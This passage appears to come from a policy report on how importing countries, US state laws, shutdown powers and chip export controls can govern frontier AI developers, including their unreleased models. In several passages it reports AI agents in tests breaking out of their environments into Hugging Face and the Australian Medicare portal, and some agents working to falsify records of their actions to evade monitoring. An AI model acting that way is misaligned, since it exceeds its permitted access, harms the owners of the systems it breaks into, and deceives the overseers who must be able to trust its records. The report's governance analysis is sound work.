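The episode is nonetheless good evidence that the threat of losing customers works. Within 18 days, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to let government evaluators test its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release, and to supply staff and computing power for the tests. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that, according to Lutnick, the company had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models. The article adds that OpenAI, under pressure from the same administration, first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the government had approved.

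Washington thus obtained tests before release, earlier than most import rules begin. But it could close every market at once, including the American one, which no importing country can do. Anthropic also made its promise only about models headed for release, not about models it keeps to itself.

### What leverage remains when the supplier's government closes the border

An importer's threat to stop sales has no force while nobody can buy the product. Between 12 and 30 June the Commission could not have punished Anthropic by keeping Fable 5 out of Europe, because the American order had already done that. The Commission held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

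The Commission kept some leverage because Anthropic's other models were still on sale in Europe and the company wanted to bring back the two suspended ones. If newer models had stayed unavailable there for years, that leverage would have faded as the older ones became obsolete. Turning to another American supplier would have helped only a little, since the US government can restrict that supplier too. French politicians responded by calling for more support for Mistral, the French developer. A strong European developer would make it easier for the EU to do without American models, and so make a threat to exclude them more believable, but it would not make tests in California safer.

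The Commission wanted Mythos because attackers might soon have something similar, and European defenders needed to find their weaknesses first. Even before Washington stepped in, this made it hard to threaten Anthropic with shutting the model out of the EU, since doing so would have hurt those defenders too. Such a threat is weak when the importer needs the product more than the seller needs that customer, so the Commission would have had to threaten Anthropic's ordinary business instead.

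American export law could also block the import conditions that would reach furthest into development. Suppose the EU made sales conditional on its own inspectors testing a company's unreleased models. Those inspectors would be foreign nationals, so under an order like the one of 12 June the company would need a licence to give them access. Just Security argues that a problem can arise even without such an order, because a model's outputs in a weapons or cyber test may themselves be controlled technology. A company could then have to break either the importer's rule or its own country's law, and it would almost certainly obey the government that can prosecute its executives.

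### When a company will comply

A simple condition describes the company's choice when no such conflict arises. Let *M* be the yearly value of the importer's market to the company, and *p* the chance that the regulator finds a breach and punishes it by closing that market. Let *C* be the cost of complying, and *U* the value of any internal use the company would have to give up, such as letting a model run experiments without human review.

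A company that complies keeps the market but bears both costs, so it is left with *M* − *C* − *U*. One that breaks the rule avoids the costs and keeps the market with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it has (1 − *p*) × *M*. Complying is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > *C* + *U*.

The numbers in this table are invented, in billions of euros a year.

| Company | *p* | *M* | *C* | *U* | *p* × *M* | *C* + *U* | Complies? |
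|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large exporter | 20% | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | Yes |
| The same exporter, when breaches are harder to find | 10% | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | No |
| The same exporter, with more valuable internal use | 20% | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 4.3 | No |
| Firm that sells only at home | 20% | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | No |

The exporter in the first row complies if the chance of punishment is above 13%. With the more valuable internal use, it complies only if the chance is above 43%. The firm that sells only at home would not comply even if the regulator were certain to catch it.

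Fines are a weaker threat in this example. If the exporter has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is €1.2 billion. Complying costs €1.3 billion, so a company that expected only one such fine would break the rule even if it were sure of being caught. The regulator has to be willing to close the market, even though this would hurt its own businesses and citizens who use the product.

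The condition can also account for a border closed by the supplier's government, if *M* is reduced by the share of the year in which the company cannot sell. An 18-day closure is about 5% of a year and lowers the 2 in the first row to 1.9, so the exporter still complies. It would stop complying if it expected to lose more than 35% of the year's sales. By this measure, the June order did little lasting damage to the EU's leverage, but a company that expected long and frequent closures would have much less reason to meet European conditions.

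Companies are more likely to comply than the formula suggests. Their managers may care about safety, or fear for the company's reputation with investors and staff. Some precautions also benefit the company, since better security protects a developer's weights from competitors. But if a regulator has never closed its market to a major AI company, companies may not believe it would, which makes them less likely to comply.

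### Where the leverage fails

The threat of losing a market fails most clearly against a developer with no foreign sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has nothing that a foreign government could shut out until its single planned product is ready. If a developer sells even one model abroad, the most an importer could do to influence development is make access for that model depend on how the company trains and uses all its models, including those it never exports. *M* would then be the value of everything the company sells in that market.

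Such a condition would be hard to enforce, because much of what happens in a laboratory cannot be seen from outside. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies' incident reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Break-ins have victims who may notice them, but if a company skipped a promised safety review before giving an internal model more freedom, probably only its employees would know.

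A regulator can raise the chance that violations are discovered. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations. The Office could also rely more on outside evaluators, since its own capacity is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that just over 40 of its staff work in the AI safety unit. In the invented example, raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 20% was enough to change the exporter's decision, so modest improvements in detection can matter a great deal.

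The exporter in the table would ignore the rule, even if it were certain to be detected and lose the market, once the internal use it had to give up was worth more than €9.7 billion a year. No leading developer seems to be in that position today, because all of them need customers to pay for training. Much of the value of automated research also comes from better products, which the company would still want to sell in Europe, so a threat to exclude those later products would also give it a reason to comply. This reasoning does not hold for a company that expects to profit without relying on foreign customers, for example by using its models to take over other industries at home or by working mainly for its own government.

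## Laws of the developer's home country

A company that can ignore Country B's rules is still subject to the laws of its home country. Those laws can bind the company itself from the day it starts to train a model, even if it hasn't sold anything.

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). Three states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes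 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Who the state laws bind, and from when

The three laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a common template and effectively a national standard, because the large developers operate in all three states.

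In each law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Because the definition includes development and storage, a model can pose a catastrophic risk under these laws before anyone outside the company has used it.

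The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenues.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Filing before development | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
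| Reports on internal use | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | As in New York |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Required independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
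| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The duties apply to a company as soon as it starts training a frontier model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an online archive's unofficial copy). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

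Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days. It would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold at the end of day 30, but California and New York would treat it as a frontier developer from day 1 because it intends to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition does not mention intent, at least in the engrossed bill (a version from before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company that had not trained a frontier model before could therefore argue that the Illinois law did not bind it until day 30.

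All three laws leave a smaller gap in the first 30 days. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the duty to report incidents covers only frontier models. If the model broke into an outside system on day 20, the company could claim that the model was not yet a frontier model. A court might well reject this claim, since the definition of a developer implies that a frontier model can still be in training, but the laws are not explicit on this point.

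### What a company owes before it releases anything

The main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, some of which concern models that no customer can buy. The company must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft by insiders or outsiders, and how it reviews the risks before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads the last provision as a response to concern about advanced systems that evade the controls on them.

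The company writes these commitments itself, and California can then enforce them with a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach. If a company's framework promised to halt training when a model showed some dangerous ability, and the company continued anyway, the state's attorney general could sue. But the company may change its framework at any time and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it could relax an inconvenient rule and continue the training run before explaining why.

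New York and Illinois also regulate development directly, but only through a filing requirement. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about its models. Officials cannot refuse it on safety grounds, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

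The company must publish the transparency report, which includes a summary of its risk assessments, only when it makes a model available to a third party. Giving outside testers access does not count, so Models 1 and 2 in the four-model example never need a report.

For internal use, the state receives confidential summaries instead, usually every three months. A model may be used internally for less time than that. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview in-house for 42 days before announcing it. If filing dates fall every 91 days and are unrelated to launch dates, the chance that one falls within a 42-day period is 42/91, or about 46%. In more than half of such cases, the state would receive its first summary covering the model after the announcement. The company would still have to assess the risks before extensive internal use, but it would not have to tell anyone the result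 at that point.

### How SB 53 applies to the 2026 break-ins

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. SB 53 is therefore the best available test of a home-country law, although it is unclear whether either incident met its definition of a "critical safety incident".

The definition has four parts. One covers stolen or altered weights and another covers loss of control, but both apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a break-in with no casualties and little damage falls far below that level. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

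The Hugging Face case might qualify under the fourth part, since some agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions. The law excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion would probably not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were only pursuing a test score.

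California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seems to doubt that the present definition is wide enough. In an executive order of 18 September, he asked a group of experts how to extend it to loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack". The definition is narrow partly because legislators cut it back. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

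A wider definition would have made a modest difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after recording the breach. California's deadline would have required a report 14 days sooner, and New York's 26 days sooner. But the report would have gone to state officials, who must keep it confidential. California may share such reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may, at its discretion, share them with "other governmental entities", which perhaps include Australia's.

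A law of the home country therefore applies to the developer earlier than an import rule does, but the disclosures it requires may not reach the people in danger. Country B would depend on officials in country A to warn it, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them to.

### Three criticisms, checked against the final laws

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53 and the RAISE Act in January 2026, before New York finished amending its law and Illinois passed its own. Among other things, they criticized the word "extensively", the use of summaries in place of data, and the lack of any independent check.

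Kwon and Casper are correct that none of the three laws defines "extensively", which lets a company decide for itself when experimental use of a model has become extensive, but this matters less than they suggest. They treat extensive use as the threshold that triggers duties on internal use. In the laws, the word applies only to the duty to review risks before deciding to use a model widely in-house. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries cover internal use of any extent. The more serious uncertainty is whether a test counts as "internal use". If it does not, the quarterly summaries could omit the activity that led to the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins.

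The criticism about summaries is valid because all three states receive a summary of "any assessment" of the risks of internal use, without the test results behind it. Officials cannot tell from a summary whether the company tested the model thoroughly or chose the easier tests. According to the Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries.

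The laws now differ on independent checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same complaint about California's law as Kwon and Casper. The group expects enforcement there to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's law also requires no audit and, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that its disclosure statements help officials know which companies to watch, but the statements do not list the models those companies run in-house.

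*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, is more favourable to SB 53. It argues that because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law should trust them to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It adds that because AI changes quickly, a law that first gathers evidence is less likely to lock in the wrong rules. Some contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that runs the law.

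SB 53 clearly relies on trusting developers, but it provides few ways to verify what they say. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years. It protects employees who report dangers and gives them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done. SB 53 includes this channel even though Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an Illinois innovation. These provisions help an official who already suspects something, but they do not give anyone a right to test an internal model. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents, so their disagreement with Kwon and Casper is mainly about whether the law is a good first step.

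Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the engrossed bill, the auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This would be the first of these laws under which someone outside the company reads the full record. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

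The Illinois audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mostly means whether it has followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) compares this kind of arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose customers before the financial crisis were the banks that issued the securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long history of testing how products fail.

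Two recently signed California laws create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and a state register of AI auditors. In his September order, Newsom told state agencies to bring both into operation faster and asked the experts whether companies should have to let such an organisation work on site in their laboratories. According to Lorica, Anthropic already voluntarily gives researchers from the evaluator METR access like that of employees.

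### Home-country laws that wait for a release

A government may choose not to regulate a developer at every stage, even when it can. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such services to the public. A Chinese company could train a very capable model, test it and use it in its own research, and the measures would not apply until it offered the model to the Chinese public. In the four-model example, if Country A is China, neither these measures nor Country B's import rule covers Models 1 and 2.

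The exemption probably reflects the purpose of the measures, which deal largely with what a public service may generate. It shows that a country's main law on generative AI can begin to apply at the same point as an import rule, even for companies on its own territory. Chinese authorities still have power over laboratories through other laws and considerable informal influence over companies.

An American bill has a similar limit. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a federal programme, run by the Department of Energy, to test advanced AI for risks including scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. As Kwon and Casper read the bill, a company that trained a 10^26 FLOP model only to automate its own research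 would arguably have to take part as well.

The bill's sanction, however, is a ban on deploying a model without taking part, and "deploy" means release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never released its model. Kwon and Casper add that officials can request a model's weights only if they know the model exists, and they would have no sign of a model used only internally. They think a company could break the duty to take part for years, until an employee reported it or the company released the model.

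The revenue threshold in the three state laws creates a similar limit. A company with annual revenues below $500 million does not have to write a framework or report on its internal use. It must report serious incidents, but the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Safe Superintelligence is presumably well below the threshold. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it could use the model in-house with few duties and almost no risk of a penalty, however dangerous the model was. Legislators chose the threshold to spare small companies, but it also makes the duties that matter most before release depend on sales.

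### Who could order a company to stop

None of the three state laws allows an official to halt a training run or the internal use of a model. The attorney general can sue for a penalty after a breach, and the training can continue in the meantime.

California came close to a stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) would have required developers to have a written safety plan, and the ability to shut the model down promptly and completely, before they began training a covered model. Newsom vetoed it. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to openly released models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature left the requirement out of SB 53, which it passed a year later.

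That criticism is strong for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, but weak for a model in testing or internal use, since every copy should be on machines the developer controls. OpenAI deactivated its internal research model within days of learning of the Hugging Face break-in.

By November 2026 the governor had changed his position. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists the recommendations he published on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs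 its own successor without human input. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the recommendations as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight. They would need legislation to take effect and are not yet binding.

US federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, a draft bill from Anthropic and a draft from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. According to a November 2026 survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, several bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment, and some would allow dangerous systems to be suspended or shut down. None of the proposals had become law by late November, so no federal official could use such a power.

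| Instrument | Status in late November 2026 | Who could stop training or internal use | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Enacted | Nobody | None would be enough |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not law | Nobody, since it bars only release | None would be enough |
| California's November recommendations | Not law | The state | An emergency, which legislators would have to define |
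| Federal proposals with shutdown provisions | Not law | Nobody until Congress passes one | None until then |
| Companies' own policies | In use | The company | Its own judgement |

The evidence a law requires before a state can order a shutdown could matter as much as the power to order one. If California had had that power in the summer of 2026 but needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, it could not have acted before the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had such evidence. The warnings that OpenAI had on 27 June and 5 July would have been enough if the law had required only evidence that a company's agents were getting out of their test environment.

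The state would also have needed to hear about those warnings in time. If the June alert had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required the developer to report it by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the break-in was already under way. A power to stop a training run is therefore of little use unless developers report near misses quickly, and none of the state laws clearly requires them to.

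A low standard of proof also has drawbacks. Developers routinely see odd behaviour in tests, which are partly meant to provoke it. If every such finding could lead to a shutdown order, staff would have a reason to look less closely or record less. The law could limit this by allowing a short suspension on modest evidence and requiring stronger evidence, presented in court, for a longer one. In early July, for example, a suspension of a week or two would have given OpenAI time to find the open route to the internet.

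### The pauses that companies chose

The only known halts to training in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at preparing its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

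The third pause came in September, when OpenAI halted work with tools on its most capable models after an agent had got through its network restrictions. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Lorica reports that OpenAI's new approach to training includes cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to test those defences.

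These pauses set the companies back, because expensive chips stood idle or did less valuable work while competitors kept training. But each pause came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI had let its tests continue after the June alert. The companies decided what to pause, for how long and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies' statements.

The federal government has so far relied on this kind of self-restraint. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An outside auditor could see more than any state official can now. But the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so a company that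 ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's disapproval.

SB 53 could make some of these promises binding without a new power to stop training. A company that wrote its conditions for a pause into its published framework would have to obey them or change them in public. But the penalty is far too small to make a company halt a valuable training run, though it is large enough to make one file a quarterly summary, which costs little. The hypothetical exporter in the earlier example would spend 300 million a year on compliance. If its only worry were penalties of 3 million each, it would have to expect more than 100 of them a year before compliance was cheaper, and more still if it counted the value of the internal use it gave up.

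Kwon and Casper suggest stronger sanctions, including penalties that rise with revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. They also mention banning a company from releasing any model until it shows that its internal use complies. This ban would make sales at home depend on compliance, as an import rule does for sales abroad, and would affect a company with many customers far more than a $3 million penalty would.

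### Cost, secrecy, definitions and reach

Paperwork is the smaller part of the cost. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold that employed ten people on these laws at $300,000 each would spend $3 million, or 0.6% of its revenue. Levi and colleagues warn of a patchwork of state laws, and companies do have to deal with three agencies, different deadlines and audits in one state. But the laws share a template, which keeps that burden moderate.

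Delay would cost more, because a stop order could idle computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a competitor in another country would not have to stop. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation and thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, accepts short delays to finish safety tests but sees competition problems in coordinated slowdowns. These concerns are a serious objection to long or frequent halts, but a much weaker one to an order to fix a leaking test environment, which a sensible company would do anyway.

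Companies also object that reports on unreleased models contain trade secrets. A description of how an agent escaped could also help an attacker. The state laws address these concerns by keeping reports on incidents and internal use out of public records and letting companies redact what they publish. California will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. Because of this secrecy, independent researchers and foreign governments cannot check whether officials responded sensibly. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear power and medicine have rules that let inspectors see confidential material without publishing it, so the need for secrecy justifies careful handling and secure premises, but not giving officials only a summary.

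The hardest problem is defining what to stop. Lorica asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. An engineer might use a coding agent to tidy up a training program, or let an agent run experiments and choose the best result. Each step looks ordinary, but together they may amount to a model designing its successor. He also doubts proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for its own research. He argues that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools. Such a rule would also expose the public to a model before anyone had learned how it behaves inside the company.

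Kwon and Casper describe two ways a law could set a threshold. It could be based on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or lets it change important systems. This would match the danger closely, but officials would have to rely on what the company told them. Alternatively, the law could set a numerical limit, such as the total computing power a company may use to run a model before an assessment. Officials could check this more easily, but the limit might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

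Security requirements avoid most of these difficulties. A rule that test computers must have no open connection to the internet, or that the company must monitor its agents for unauthorised activity, does not depend on a theory of self-improvement. Lorica finds such rules the least controversial of the proposals, and they would have addressed the direct cause of several of the 2026 break-ins. They would do less to stop a model from corrupting its successor inside a well-secured laboratory.

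The last objection is that a single state's law has limited reach. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and used only in California. SB 53 has no such clause and binds any "person" who trains a frontier model, but California could not easily enforce it against a company with no presence there. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with approaches abroad, finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

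A federal statute could solve the problem of state borders, but it could also override state laws such as SB 53 and replace them with weaker duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the federal standard because the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Even a strong federal law would bind foreign developers only where they did business in the United States, so for a laboratory in China, the United States would again be in the position of Country B.

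## Controls on computing power

A laboratory in China may sell nothing in the United States and have no office there, but it still needs chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Training a frontier model takes so many chips for so long that a government can sometimes detect it, demand a report on it or prevent it, even if the developer never sells the model.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

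*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas anyone can copy code, data or a finished model. Officials can measure and verify computing power. Finally, a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

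The length of a training run is its total computation divided by the combined speed of the chips. If a developer has 10,000 chips and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second. They would need 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three American state laws. The assumed speed is about the maximum for Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips run below their maximum in real training because they wait for data from one another, but newer chips are faster.

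| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (US state threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 154 days | 4.2 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

Larger clusters give officials less time to react. With 100,000 chips, a training run might be nearly over by the time it passed 10^26 FLOP and triggered a duty. A computation threshold therefore works better if the duty begins when a developer plans to pass it.

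### The reporting duty of 2023 and checks on cloud customers

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The duty applied whether or not the company sold the model, so it covered Models 1 and 2 in the four-model example as well as Models 3 and 4. Owners of clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. The 10,000-chip cluster could perform only a tenth as many, so its owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

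The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which a company that wilfully withholds information can be fined up to $10,000 and its managers imprisoned for up to a year. The order gave officials information but no power to block a training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Lawmakers have kept using computation thresholds because, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts it, a threshold can easily, "albeit imperfectly, pre-identify" systems that may be dangerous. A developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance, but it learns what the model can do only by training and testing it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats training compute as an initial filter for models that officials should examine more closely.

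A developer can also rent chips, in which case its name never appears in a chipmaker's sales records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities when they open accounts, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Companies that failed to verify identities would have risked fines or prosecution. The department had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the order.

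### Chip exports in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rules apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. They bind whoever ships or holds the chips, and they cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS can refuse a licence or cut a company off from future supplies, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

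The United States bars Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, from China but has loosened the rules for an older chip, the H200. Since January 2026 BIS has considered H200 licences case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an outside laboratory must test the chips, buyers must screen their own customers, and chips that pass through the United States on the way are subject to a 25% tariff.

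BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The internet company Tencent was approved for 150,000. At the rate assumed above, a cluster of 150,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. It is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived, because Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to favour Chinese chipmakers, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia stopped its shipments that month without explanation.

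Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. BIS restricted this trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or 21 other listed countries, or in Macau. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*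 (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved firms.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs a licence to start serving a Chinese company with chips it already owns, even if it bought them long before. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies.

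The rule also brings back identity checks in another form. A chip supplier must find out how the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation. These checks identify the customer, and sometimes the company the customer trains models for, but not what the models can do.

A court could still strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

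### The supplier's position and the buyer's

An export control gives influence to the country that supplies what developers need to build models, whereas an import rule gives it to the country that buys the finished models. If a third country, C, makes the chips in the four-model example, it can withhold the chips the firm uses to train all four models, including one the firm never intends to sell. Country B can threaten only the sales of Model 4. Country C can also put pressure on a developer that has no foreign customers, which import rules can't do.

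Few countries are in C's position. The United States is, because of its chip designers, and so is Taiwan, which manufactures most advanced chips. The EU has some similar influence through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But withholding those machines would take years to have an effect, and it would affect chip production everywhere. Australia has nothing similar to withhold. Export controls also did nothing to prevent the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that can buy chips at home.

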